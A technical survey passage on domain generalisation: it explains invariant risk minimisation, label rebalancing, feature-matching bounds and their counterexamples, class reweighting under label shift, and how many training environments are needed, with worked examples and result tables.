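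*Data augmentation* can enforce counterfactual invariance directly, without knowledge of the causal structure. The developer alters each training input in ways that change only the spurious factor, for example by brightening a photograph, and requires the network to give both versions the same representation. Wang and Veitch prove that this yields the best counterfactually invariant predictor if the alterations cover every possible value of the spurious factor. In practice the alterations rarely cover every value, because the factor is unknown. An alteration may also change something that matters, as when recolouring a photograph of a bird makes the bird look like another species.

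### When invariance gives good predictions

Even a perfectly invariant representation leads to reliable predictions only in some structures. It does in the medical-test structure, because the probability of disease given C is the same at every hospital. The best classifier that uses C at one hospital is therefore also the best at any other, provided the training data include the relevant values of C (the support condition). Under the same condition, *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* proves a similar guarantee for images: a predictor that minimises the training loss and uses only the core factors that determine the label's probability is also optimal in a new environment.

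When the label causes the input, the loss can change only through label frequencies:

loss in a new environment = Σ_y P_new(Y = y) · (average loss within class y)

The average loss within each class is the same in every environment, but the overall loss depends on how common each class is. A screening model that misses 20% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones has an error rate of 6.5% at a clinic where 10% of patients are sick and 12.5% at one where half are. Its predicted probabilities will also be off, because they reflect the label frequencies at the training clinics. Wang and Veitch expect label frequencies to shift only modestly in many applications, in which case a classifier trained on the invariant representation is close to the best possible one.

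No independence condition guarantees generalisation when a hidden influence U acts on the label. U may change how the text affects the vote, so that long reviews count as helpful for electronics but tedious for books. Removing all information about the writer's mood does not solve this, because no fixed classifier is right for both. A guarantee may still be possible under further assumptions, for instance that the effects of U and the text on the label are additive.

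### What rebalancing the labels assumes

Wang and Veitch show that equalising label frequencies before IRM, an apparently harmless and common step, changes which causal structure the method suits.

In the anti-causal structure, plain IRM usually has no useful solution, because the disease is more common at some clinics than others and so the best classifier on top of C differs between them. Rebalanced IRM removes the difference in label frequencies by weighting each example by P₀(y)/Pₑ(y), where P₀ is a fixed set of label frequencies. The weighted loss is then an average of the losses within each class, with the same class weights in every environment. If the representation is class-conditionally independent of the environment, these losses are the same functions of the classifier everywhere, so one classifier minimises the weighted loss in every environment. Rebalanced IRM therefore suits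 the anti-causal structure, while plain IRM suits the medical-test structure.

They tested this on two-bit versions of the coloured digits, with one bit for shape and one for colour. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with it between 80% and 95% of the time in four training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. In one version the label is drawn first and determines the shape, and the share of label 1 varies from 10% to 90% across the training environments. In the other the shape comes first and determines the label, and the share of high digits varies over the same range. Converted to probabilities of label 1, the outputs of the trained predictors were:

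| Data | Method | High, red | High, green | Low, red | Low, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes shape | IRMv1 | 93% | 28% | 48% | 4% |
| Label causes shape | Rebalanced IRMv1 | 76% | 75% | 25% | 26% |
| Shape causes label | IRMv1 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Shape causes label | Rebalanced IRMv1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Plain IRMv1 and IRMv1 with rebalancing each learned the shape rule on one dataset and failed on the other. Where the label causes the shape, plain IRMv1 kept using colour and was right only 42.5% of the time in the test environment, compared with 75% after rebalancing. Where the shape causes the label, rebalancing removed the stable relation between them. The probability that a high digit has label 1 was 75% in every training environment before weighting, but ranged from 56% to 88% afterwards, so no useful feature looked invariant and the method predicted a constant.

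The original coloured digits could not have shown any of this because their labels are balanced, so the data fit either direction of causation, and plain and rebalanced IRM give the same answer. Researchers also disagree about the direction. Wang and Veitch describe the benchmark as anti-causal, but Arjovsky and colleagues generated each label from the digit's shape and then chose the colour to match the label, as in the second version above.

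Evidence from larger datasets is less direct. Wang and Veitch note that Tachet des Combes and colleagues found class-conditional methods consistently better than marginal ones. They attribute this to the benchmarks, where the label mostly causes the image, but this explanation came after the results. The same pattern would appear wherever label frequencies differ between environments, because exact marginal independence then conflicts with accurate prediction regardless of the direction of causation.

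### A case where matching within classes fails

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, constructed a small problem in which a representation satisfies class-conditional independence exactly and still fails in a new environment. A stable quantity c determines the label, which is 1 if c ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The model does not observe c directly. It receives x₁ = c + α and x₂ = α, where α is a constant that depends on the environment. Within each class, c is spread evenly over a range:

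| Environment | α | c when the label is 1 | c when the label is 0 | x₁ when the label is 1 | x₁ when the label is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

In training, the shift in α exactly cancels the shift in c, so x₁ has the same distribution within each class in both environments. A classifier that predicts label 1 when x₁ is at least 1.5 makes no training errors. In the test environment it correctly classifies only a quarter of the examples with label 1, so its accuracy is 62.5% if the labels are balanced. No other threshold in the gap between the classes, which runs from 1 to 2, raises this above 75%. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers c and gives perfect accuracy in every environment, but it violates class-conditional independence.

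Under Wang and Veitch's rule, the suitable condition here is predictive invariance rather than class-conditional independence, because c causes the label and the distribution of c within each class changes. The good representation, x₁ − x₂, satisfies predictive invariance, but so does x₁, since every value of x₁ implies the same label in both training environments. With balanced labels, x₁ meets all three conditions. Choosing the right condition therefore allows x₁ − x₂ but does not exclude x₁, the bad representation.

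Mahajan and colleagues prove that class-conditional matching does lead to a representation that depends on the environment only through the stable feature if that feature has the same distribution within each class everywhere, as in the anti-causal structure. Their experiments suggest that this may not be enough in practice. They used a synthetic dataset with two features. One has a simple linear relation to the label, which added noise disturbs in 0% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 100% in the test environment. The other feature has a more complicated relation to the label that stays the same. The stable feature had similar distributions in the two training environments, but class-conditional methods gained little:

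| Method | Test accuracy, marginal version | Test accuracy, class-conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 53.0% | 55.9% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 62.9% | 58.9% |
| Correlation alignment | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Ordinary training scored 57.6%. Most of these averages varied by several points between runs. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that the network learns the simple feature first, then lowers the penalty by shifting that feature's distributions until they match rather than discarding it.

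Accuracy rose to 77.8% when they instead penalised differences between the representations of examples that came from different environments but had the same value of the stable feature. This resembles enforcing counterfactual invariance pair by pair, but it requires knowing the value of the stable feature, which a developer normally would not. For real images, they propose matching pictures of the same object, such as photographs of one person from two angles. If nobody has recorded the matches, their algorithm guesses them. They also prove that the stable features cannot in general be identified from the data, even when the objects are known and the data include interventions on the environment.

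### Choosing the structure from data

The simplest way to find the causal structure is to ask someone who knows the subject. A doctor can say that retinopathy damages blood vessels and not the reverse. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* argues that knowing the causal direction is essential. This knowledge is harder to get when an input mixes many kinds of measurement. Wang and Veitch also leave open how often real shifts fit any of their three structures.

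Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, proposed choosing among the three conditions automatically. During training, their method measures how far the current representation violates each condition, using a kernel measure of dependence. It then minimises

(highest loss in any training environment) + λ · (soft minimum of the three violations)

The soft minimum is close to the smallest violation but still gives some weight to the others, which keeps the method from settling on one condition too early. The rationale is that an accurate representation can satisfy the condition that matches the true structure, but would have to discard useful information to satisfy either of the others.

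This works only if every accurate representation clearly violates both wrong conditions. Behnam and Wang show that C itself does, but they in effect assume it for other representations. The assumption is false in the example of Mahajan and colleagues, where x₁ is perfectly accurate in training and violates no condition. The consistency proof for the two conditional measures also assumes that the noise around each prediction does not depend on the quantity used to predict. Class labels generally break this assumption, because a label is less variable when its probability is 90% than when it is 50%.

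On synthetic data that met the requirements, Behnam and Wang identified the right structure in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 examples and at least 95% with 5,000. For data with the medical-test structure, accuracy rose from 71.5% with two environments to 89% with three and 96.5% with four. They also built five test problems from published causal networks, none of them anti-causal, and chose correctly in 75% to 95% of runs.

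The image results are weaker evidence on whether the method finds the true structure. On the coloured digits, it selected class-conditional independence, which Behnam and Wang count as correct, in 92% of runs. But shape satisfies all three conditions there, so the data cannot show which structure is true. Test accuracy was 45.2%, above the 27.2% from ordinary training but below the 50% expected from guessing. CIRCE, which enforces class-conditional independence throughout, scored 10.3%, the result expected from following colour alone. Enforcing that condition was therefore not sufficient for good test accuracy, even if it is the right one.

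Behnam and Wang also applied the method to PACS, a benchmark with the same seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The method selected predictive invariance when they held out the photographs or the cartoons, and class-conditional independence when they held out the paintings or the sketches. In all four cases, a statistical test rejected an exact fit to any of the three conditions, so they describe each choice only as the closest match. With a fixed pretrained network and a penalty weight chosen by test accuracy, the method's average accuracy was 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary training. When they trained the whole network and held out the photographs, the method scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%.

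## Why can features that match across environments still fail in a new one?

A representation can have exactly the same distribution in two environments and allow perfect predictions in one, yet lead to a wrong prediction for every example in the other. Matching features therefore cannot guarantee good predictions, even when the training objective reaches its minimum. The theory that first motivated feature matching allows for such failures through a term that training does not measure.

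### The bound behind feature matching

Ben-David and colleagues studied a labelled environment, the *source*, and an unlabelled one, the *target*. For two-class problems, they bounded the target error of any classifier h in a chosen class:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + d + λ

The distance d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on source data and how often it disagrees on target data. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach. With finite data, the bound also includes a term for sampling error.

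The proof compares h with the classifier h* that reaches this lowest sum:

1. Whenever h is wrong on a target example, either h* is wrong too or the two classifiers disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the target disagreement rate.
2. By the definition of d, the target disagreement rate is at most the source disagreement rate plus d.
3. Whenever the two classifiers disagree on a source example, one of them is wrong. The source disagreement rate is therefore at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

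Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ.

Domain-adversarial training and similar methods use source labels to lower the source error and inputs from both environments to lower the distance d. Computing λ requires target labels, and the usual argument for matching assumes that λ is small. Johansson and colleagues object that this argument holds only for a fixed representation. Once a network learns Φ, classifiers can use only Φ(X), so λ becomes a minimum over a smaller class of classifiers. They prove that moving from the raw input to a representation can never raise d or lower λ. Training can therefore reduce both the source error and d while the target error grows.

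### Two examples of perfect matching

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which λ rises from 0 to 1. The input x is a single number, and the representation z shifts the source and the target onto the same interval:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Input x, evenly spread | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Label is 1 when | x > −1/2 | x < 3/2 |
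| Representation | z = x + 1 | z = x − 1 |
| Range of z, evenly spread | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Label is 1 when | z > 1/2 | z < 1/2 |

Before the shift, the rule "label 1 if x is between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no errors in either environment, so λ = 0. After the shift, the two distributions are identical and d = 0, but every value of z has opposite labels in the source and the target. Any prediction is therefore right in one environment and wrong in the other, so every classifier's two errors sum to 1, and λ = 1. A classifier with no source errors gets every target example wrong. The bound still holds, but it only limits the target error to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which is true of any classifier.

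Mapping target inputs to z = 2 − x instead would have worked. The target still fills the interval from 0 to 1, but its label is now 1 when z > 1/2, as in the source. Both representations have zero source error and zero distance, so the objective does not favour the one that works.

That example needs a representation that treats source and target inputs differently, but Johansson and colleagues show that selecting one of two measured variables can cause the same failure. Both variables, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1, and in both environments the label is 1 whenever x₂ is positive. The two variables always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. The examples are spread evenly over the allowed combinations, so each variable on its own has the same distribution in both environments.

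| Representation | Rule learned from the source | Distance d | Source error | Target error | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Label 1 if x₁ < 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| x₂ | Label 1 if x₂ > 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The printed version of the example mistakenly names x₂ as the variable that fails and reverses the threshold rule for x₁. These errors don't affect the conclusion. Although a perfect matching representation exists and the relation between the full input and the label never changes, no method can identify x₂ as the right choice from source labels and target inputs alone.

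Labels from both environments would show that x₁ predicts no better than chance on the pooled data, and both class-conditional independence and predictive invariance would then exclude it. Domain generalisation provides such labels, but only for the training environments. If these all resembled the source, x₁ would satisfy all three independence conditions and still fail in a new environment that resembled the target.

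### Can the missing term be measured?

Zhao and colleagues derive a second bound that replaces λ with the difference between the two environments' labelling rules, averaged over the source inputs or the target inputs, whichever gives the smaller result. For the shifted intervals this term is 1, because the rules differ at every z. The term is zero if the probability of each label given z is the same in both environments, and a low source error and a small distance are then enough for a low target error. A stable rule for the full input does not ensure that these probabilities match. In the example with x₁, the label rule is the same everywhere given x₁ and x₂ together, but it reverses given x₁ alone.

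Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this term also has no definite value when the two environments contain different inputs, because the source data do not determine a source rule for inputs that occur only in the target. In Zhao and colleagues' example, before the shift, extending the source rule "label 1 if x > −1/2" to the target gives a difference of 1/2, but the rule "label 1 if x is between −1/2 and 3/2" fits the source equally well and gives a difference of 0.

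Chen and Xia instead use optimal transport to pair source examples with nearby target examples, and average the difference between the paired labels. Their bound on the target error adds two terms to the source error, which are this average and the transport distance, each multiplied by a constant. Both constants depend on the loss, and the one for the distance also depends on how sharply the classifier's output can change. The bound applies to both regression and classification. Estimating it requires target labels, so it can help diagnose a failure but cannot guide training when those labels are missing.

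They applied the bound to a competition in which participants predicted a transition temperature for enzymes from unseen families. With 60 families as the source and each of 120 others as a target, large differences in the relation between input and label accounted for the failure to generalise. Matching the inputs more closely would not have removed those differences. On the coloured digits, however, networks trained to match features with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or correlation alignment tended to have lower bounds and lower test errors than networks trained in the ordinary way.

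### The cost of matching when label frequencies differ

Both counterexamples have balanced labels. If label frequencies differ between environments, marginal independence has a cost that no choice of representation can avoid. When I(Z;E) = 0,

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,E) = I(Z;E) + I(Z;Y | E) = I(Z;Y | E) ≤ H(Y | E)

The first inequality holds because Z contains at least as much information about the label and the environment together as about the label alone. The last holds because Z cannot remove more uncertainty about the label than there is.

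Suppose 90% of examples are positive in one environment and 10% in another of the same size. The pooled labels have 1 bit of uncertainty, but only 0.47 bits remain once the environment is known. A representation that is marginally independent of the environment can therefore carry at most 0.47 bits about the label, even if the input determines the label completely. If matching is imperfect, this limit rises by I(Z;E), the mutual information between the representation Z and the environment E.

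With two labels, even 0.47 bits is out of reach. The best possible representation in this example has three values, each equally common in both environments:

| Value of Z | Share of each environment | Label where 90% are positive | Label where 10% are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Positive | Positive |
| B | 80% | Positive | Negative |
| C | 10% | Negative | Negative |

A and C reveal the label, but B reveals nothing about it in the pooled data, so Z contains 0.2 bits of information about the label. No marginally independent representation can contain more, because the share of positives at a given value of Z must differ between the environments by at least 0.8 on average, and the larger the difference, the less that value can reveal in the pooled data.

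Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a corresponding limit on errors, with groups of people in place of environments. If Z has the same distribution in both environments, any classifier that uses Z predicts "positive" at the same rate r in both. Where the true share of positives is p, at least |p − r| of the predictions must be wrong. The two errors therefore sum to at least

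|0.9 − r| + |r − 0.1| ≥ 0.8

The representation in the table reaches this limit. Predicting "positive" for A and B gives error rates of 0% in one environment and 80% in the other. Always predicting "positive" is only slightly worse, with error rates of 10% and 90%.

At least one environment must have an error of 40% or more. In domain adaptation, the target is likely to have the larger error, because training uses only source labels. If the source error reaches zero, the target error is at least 80%. The average error can still be low if the environment with the high error is small. If that environment supplies 5% of the data, an 80% error there adds only four percentage points to the average.

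Zhao and colleagues had earlier proved a more general limit:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(representations))²

The formula applies when the labels differ between source and target at least as much as the representations do. d_JS is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between the source and target distributions. For labels that are 90% and 10% positive, the divergence is 0.53, so with perfect matching the errors must sum to at least 0.27. This limit is much weaker than 0.8, but the formula also covers imperfect matching, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues extend it to any number of classes. Giving the source and target separate feature extractors does not avoid the limit. For the shifted intervals, the labels are balanced, so both limits are zero even though the errors sum to 1.

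Matching can also do damage before it is exact. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) show that if each class already has the same representation distribution in both environments, the MMD between the environments equals the difference in label frequencies times the MMD between the classes. When label frequencies differ, a penalty on the distance between environments therefore also pushes the classes together. If a class makes up 90% of one environment and 10% of the other, the factor is 0.8. At 55% and 45%, it is only 0.1, so this effect is much smaller.

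### Evidence from digit recognition

Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digits, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose digit frequencies differ. In all four transfer tasks, target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept rising. The theory predicts this pattern if further training mainly improves the matching. But the collections also differ in writing style and image quality, and adversarial training can be unstable, so these results alone do not show that matching caused the decline.

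Johansson and colleagues deliberately changed the label frequencies by using MNIST as the source and the same collection with some digits removed as the target. The source contains every kind of image in the target, so ordinary training should work well. Domain-adversarial training became steadily less accurate as they removed more digits. In a second experiment, they printed the target digits over photographs. Adversarial training helped when the label frequencies were similar, but with enough digits missing it did no better than ordinary training.

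They then froze the adversarially trained features and fitted a new classifier using target labels. This classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on labelled target data. The features had evidently kept most of the information about the digits, but a classifier fitted to the source could not use it correctly in the target. The same failure occurs with the shifted intervals, where z determines the label in each environment but the rule differs between environments.

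### Matching the support instead of the distribution

Johansson and colleagues argue that equal distributions are a stricter requirement than prediction needs. It can be enough for the source to cover the target, so that every value of Z found in the target also occurs reasonably often in the source. Their *support sufficiency divergence* looks only at values of Z whose source probability is below a threshold ε, and adds up how far the target probability exceeds the source probability there. The resulting bound, for an error between 0 and 1, is

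target error ≤ reweighted source error + support divergence + η

The weight of each source example is the target probability of its Z divided by the source probability, so values of Z that are more common in the target than in the source count for more. If the source probability is below ε, the weight is 1. The term η is the extra target error that can arise because Φ discards information.

Suppose the source is 90% positive, the target is 10% positive, and Z records the label. Marginal independence rules out this representation, but its support divergence is zero for ε = 0.1 because both values are common enough in the source. Positive source examples get a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 and negative ones a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. With little data, the weight of 9 makes the estimated error noisy, but the representation can still give perfect predictions.

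Support matching therefore removes the conflict with label frequencies, but it doesn't rule out x₁ in the two-variable example. This variable takes the same values in both environments, so its source error and support divergence are both zero. η accounts for all of the target error, and again it can't be measured without target labels. Because η is zero when Φ is invertible, Johansson and colleagues suggest training the network to reconstruct the input from Z. In this example, Z would then have to keep both variables, and the support divergence would rise to 1 because the source contains no examples in which x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. The developer would see that the target lies outside the source's support, but would still not know which variable predicts the label there.

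### Reweighting the classes before matching

Tachet des Combes and colleagues keep distribution matching but first weight the source examples to imitate the class frequencies in the target. They assume *generalised label shift*, meaning that some representation satisfies class-conditional independence across the source and the target. Ordinary label shift requires this of the raw input, which is unrealistic when the source contains computer-generated images and the target contains photographs.

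If a representation satisfies generalised label shift, the source and target errors of any classifier that uses it sum to at most twice the classifier's highest source error in any class. For example, if a classifier is wrong on at most 5% of each class in the source, its source and target errors sum to at most 10%, however much the label frequencies differ. If the representation instead had the same marginal distribution in both environments, with 90% positives in one and 10% in the other, the two errors would sum to at least 80%.

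The assumption is about the unlabelled target, so nobody can verify it from the training data. In the shifted intervals example, reweighting changes nothing because the labels are balanced and every weight is 1. The weighted distributions already match, even though the two classes have swapped places.

To test the method, they used standard transfer tasks and harder versions in which they kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes. The accuracies below compare ordinary training with domain-adversarial matching, with and without the weights:

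| Task | Ordinary training | Matching | Matching, estimated weights | Matching, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Digits, classes unbalanced | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Visda | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| Visda, classes unbalanced | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, classes unbalanced | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Unbalancing the classes removed much of the benefit of plain matching, and reweighting restored most of it. On the unbalanced digits, using the true weights only in the adversary's loss raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while using weights only in the classifier's loss raised it to 84.5%. This is good evidence that matching unequal class frequencies caused most of the drop in accuracy. It also supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation for their declining accuracy curves. In 100 more tasks using different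 subsets of the digit classes, reweighting improved domain-adversarial training every time, by an average of 6.55 percentage points.

These figures are the best test accuracies reached at any point in training, and a developer without target labels could not identify that point. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, ran a stricter comparison on 560 pairs of source and target datasets, using only source data to decide when to stop training. The weighted methods of Tachet des Combes and colleagues still improved on their unweighted versions, but they often did worse than ordinary training on the source when label frequencies differed severely between source and target.

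Garg and colleagues got better results from two simple corrections that work with almost any adaptation method:

1. Before each pass through the data, resample the source so that its classes are equally common, and do the same for the target using the model's own predicted labels.
2. After training, multiply each predicted class probability by the estimated frequency of that class in the target, and rescale the results to sum to 1.

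If a model trained on balanced classes gives an example a 60% probability of being positive, but only 10% of target examples are positive, the corrected probability is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36) = 14%. The two corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts in label frequencies, and changed it by less than half a point when there was no shift. Combined with these corrections, an adversarial method was best on tabular data and a method that trains on its own predicted labels was best on images. On text, ordinary training with only the second correction was best.

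All these estimates of label frequencies rely on unlabelled target inputs, which are not available in domain generalisation.

### What generalisation requires

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, ask what a model needs in order to be optimal in every possible environment, including unseen ones. They assume that certain stable factors determine the probability of each label, that the input contains enough information about these factors, and that the training environments together cover all their values. They then derive two necessary conditions:

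1. The model must be optimal in every training environment.
2. The representation must keep all the information that the input contains about the stable features, though it may keep other information too.

Neither condition guarantees success in a new environment, since a model that also uses a spurious feature can satisfy both. Being optimal in every training environment is sufficient if the representation also depends only on the stable factors, if the training environments cover every combination of stable and spurious factors, or if the model remains optimal under every change to the input that preserves the stable features.

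With only a few training environments, nobody can verify any of these further requirements. Vuong and colleagues therefore treat matching as a way to narrow down the models that fit the training data, in the hope that those left depend only on stable factors. This improves the chances of generalising only if a good model remains among them. When label frequencies differ between environments, strong matching can exclude every good model, and so violate a necessary condition for generalisation while promoting a sufficient one. For example, suppose the input determines the label, and 90% of cases are positive in one training environment and 10% in another. A model with no errors exists, but exact matching forces an error of at least 40% in one of the two environments.

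If anything, exact matching is weaker than this argument implies. When the stable factors are more common in some environments than in others, exact matching excludes the representation it is supposed to find. However, the necessary conditions apply to a model that is optimal in every environment, which is a very high standard. A method can violate them and still do better than ordinary training, as plain matching did on the unbalanced digits (83.2% against 75.7%).

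Vuong and colleagues varied the weight of an information-bottleneck penalty to test how much it matters to keep information. On PACS, raising the weight from 1 to 100 reduced average accuracy from 88.1% to 75.8%. With sketches as the unseen environment, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 44.1%. Too much compression can remove features that a new environment needs, but this experiment did not involve matching.

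Their own method matches representations only among examples for which the model predicts the same label probabilities. If the model is optimal in every training environment, such examples have the same label frequencies everywhere, so matching them need not reduce accuracy. Averaged over five image benchmarks, the method scored 64.6%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training, 62.6% for domain-adversarial matching and 62.0% for matching within true classes. On VLCS, for example, it scored 76.4% and domain-adversarial matching scored 78.6%, although the paper describes its method as the best on every dataset. The averages fit the explanation that ordinary matching fails because it breaks a necessary condition, but a difference of one or two points in final accuracy does not show that the other methods had lost information about the stable features.

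## How many training environments are needed, and can more of them hurt?

An independence condition compares only the environments in the training data. For example, in a large family of environments like the coloured digits, shape might agree with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour might agree with the label 85% of the time in 95% of the environments, but only 10% of the time in the other 5%, the reversed environments. If no reversed environment is in the training data, colour satisfies all three independence conditions exactly, and a model that relies on it is wrong 90% of the time in a reversed environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that a method without test data must assume that training and test environments share some invariance.

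With n environments chosen at random, the chance of missing every reversed one is 0.95ⁿ. That is 86% for three environments, 60% for ten and 5% for 59. This chance does not depend on the number of images in each environment. A million images from one environment show precisely how colour relates to the label there, but not how that relation varies elsewhere. The number of environments and the number of examples in each are therefore separate sample sizes, and both matter.

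### How many environments are enough?

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that training and test environments are drawn at random from the same family, and that at least one available classifier has a tolerable error in every environment. They do not assume that the environments resemble one another or that any feature is stable. They seek a classifier whose error is at most τ in all but a small share γ of environments.

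Their answer depends on what they call the *domain shattering dimension* d, the size of the largest set of environments that a class of classifiers *shatters*. The class shatters a set if, for every subset, some classifier in the class has an error below τ − α in the subset's environments and above τ in the rest, where the margin α separates good performance from bad. Shattering three hospitals takes eight classifiers, one for each subset. When d is large, good results at a few hospitals are weak evidence of good results at the others, because some classifiers do well at exactly those hospitals and badly elsewhere.

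For the digits, suppose the only classifiers are the shape rule and the colour rule, with τ = 35% and α = 5 percentage points. In a reversed environment, the shape rule has an error of 25% and the colour rule 90%, so the two rules shatter that single environment. Shattering two environments would take four classifiers, so d = 1.

Dwork and colleagues analyse a method that minimises the highest error in any training environment. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of environments where its error exceeds τ is at most

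γ ≤ C · (d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

where C is a constant that they do not specify. Halving γ therefore takes roughly twice as many environments. They also prove that no method can do much better in general, since γ must be at least of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. This lower bound uses a slightly stricter error threshold and may require adding a few environments to the family.

Once the training data include one reversed environment, minimising the highest error across environments selects shape, because colour's highest error rises from 15% to 90%. But ordinary training keeps colour however many random environments it uses, because colour's average accuracy across the family is 81%, compared with 75% for shape.

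The dimension d is never much larger than the *VC dimension* v, the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. It is at most of order v · log(1/α). So if a class can be learned from a finite sample in one environment, it can be learned across the family from a finite number of environments. The dimension can also be much smaller than v. For example, if every hospital closely resembles one of ten typical hospitals, meaning that any reasonably good classifier has nearly the same error at both, then d is at most ten.

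These results do not give a developer a number of hospitals to recruit, because the dimension is generally difficult to compute, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge. The results also apply to a different method from invariant risk minimisation, whose known guarantees in the linear case depend on the number of spurious features instead.

### Do too few environments explain the failures?

Specialised methods often do no better than ordinary training on DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark collection. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, attribute this to a shortage of training environments. They prove that, in the worst case, every learning algorithm needs a minimum number of environments to reach a small test error, even with a large sample from each. In their experiments on DomainBed, test accuracy rose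 steadily with the number of training environments.

A worst-case bound shows that having too few environments can cause failure, but not that it caused the failures on a particular benchmark. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) offer another explanation in *Finding lost DG*. They bound the error in unseen environments using the model's complexity, and argue that methods differ mainly in how they balance complexity against training error. They recommend ordinary training with regularisation, tuned by holding out one training environment at a time. Both explanations could be true, since a more complex model generally needs more environments.

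Adding environments helped in other experiments too. On PACS, *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) found that each added environment improved ordinary training, even when it looked very different from the test environment. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that more environments helped on noisy digits and dark photographs, while the advantage of specialised methods over ordinary training shrank. In *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025), test error on a toy problem with two crescents of points fell below 10% with 20 environments and below 5% with more than 50. The paper's method learns how the classifier should vary between environments, so its success is not evidence for invariance.

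### How many examples does each environment need?

The method that Dwork and colleagues analyse needs an accurate estimate of every classifier's error in every training environment. The number of examples required per environment therefore rises slowly as environments are added, in proportion to v + log(n/δ). Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, studies the average error instead. Random errors from different environments partly cancel in an average, so the requirement falls:

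examples per environment ≥ A/n + B

A depends on the accuracy and confidence required. B depends on the complexity of the classifiers and on how clearly the inputs determine the labels. The result assumes two labels, a bounded loss, a finite VC dimension and few inputs for which both labels are almost equally likely. With Zheng's illustrative constants and a tolerance of 0.1, A is 921 and B is 50. Ten environments need 142 examples each, and adding more environments cannot lower the requirement below 50 examples each.

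Even if the underlying bound is correct, the formula underestimates the number of examples needed, because Zheng drops a positive term when solving for it. With that term included, ten environments need 275 examples each.

The proof also contains a more serious error. It assumes that the average training loss of one shared classifier is no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each environment, when in fact it is no lower. Suppose that two environments give every input opposite labels. Separate classifiers can be perfect, but any shared classifier has an average error of 50%, while Zheng's bound on the difference shrinks to zero as the data grow. The step is valid if one classifier is best in every environment, but that is a much stronger assumption than the one Dwork and colleagues make, which is that a tolerable classifier exists.

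For unseen environments, Zheng adds a term to the bound for the average distance between the training and test distributions. More examples from the same environments do not reduce this term, and it can be so large that the bound allows any error. The same term appears in Zheng (2026), *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, on regularisation when examples are scarce. That paper's method minimises the average loss plus λ times the squared size of the prediction function, measured in a space defined by a kernel. Zheng concludes that a larger λ brings the training error closer to the expected error.

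The bound in that result shrinks too fast as the total number of examples N grows. When one of its terms is negligible, the bound shrinks as 1/N^1.5, whereas the random error in an average of N independent examples generally shrinks only as 1/√N. The proof rescales the error by N without rescaling the rest of the inequality. Even a close match between training and expected error would not guarantee accuracy, because a very large λ forces the predictions towards a constant, which can have equally high training and expected error. Neither paper reports experiments.

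The variety of the environments matters as well as their number. Zheng cites earlier work with Teng in which a few training environments suffice if they differ enough. In the digits family, deliberately including one reversed environment achieves what would otherwise take about 59 random ones.

### Can more environments hurt?

Nguyen and colleagues raise the opposite concern. They prove that, under exact class-conditional independence, the label information that the best representation keeps never rises as environments are added. If K′ contains all the environments in K and possibly more,

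highest I(Z;Y) under K′ ≤ highest I(Z;Y) under K

The proof works by counting constraints. Three environments form three pairs, and the representation must match within each class for every pair. Ten environments form 45 pairs, including the original three. Any representation that satisfies all 45 constraints also satisfies the original three, so adding environments can shrink the set of permitted representations but never enlarge it. The best representation in the smaller set therefore cannot contain more label information than the best one in the larger set.

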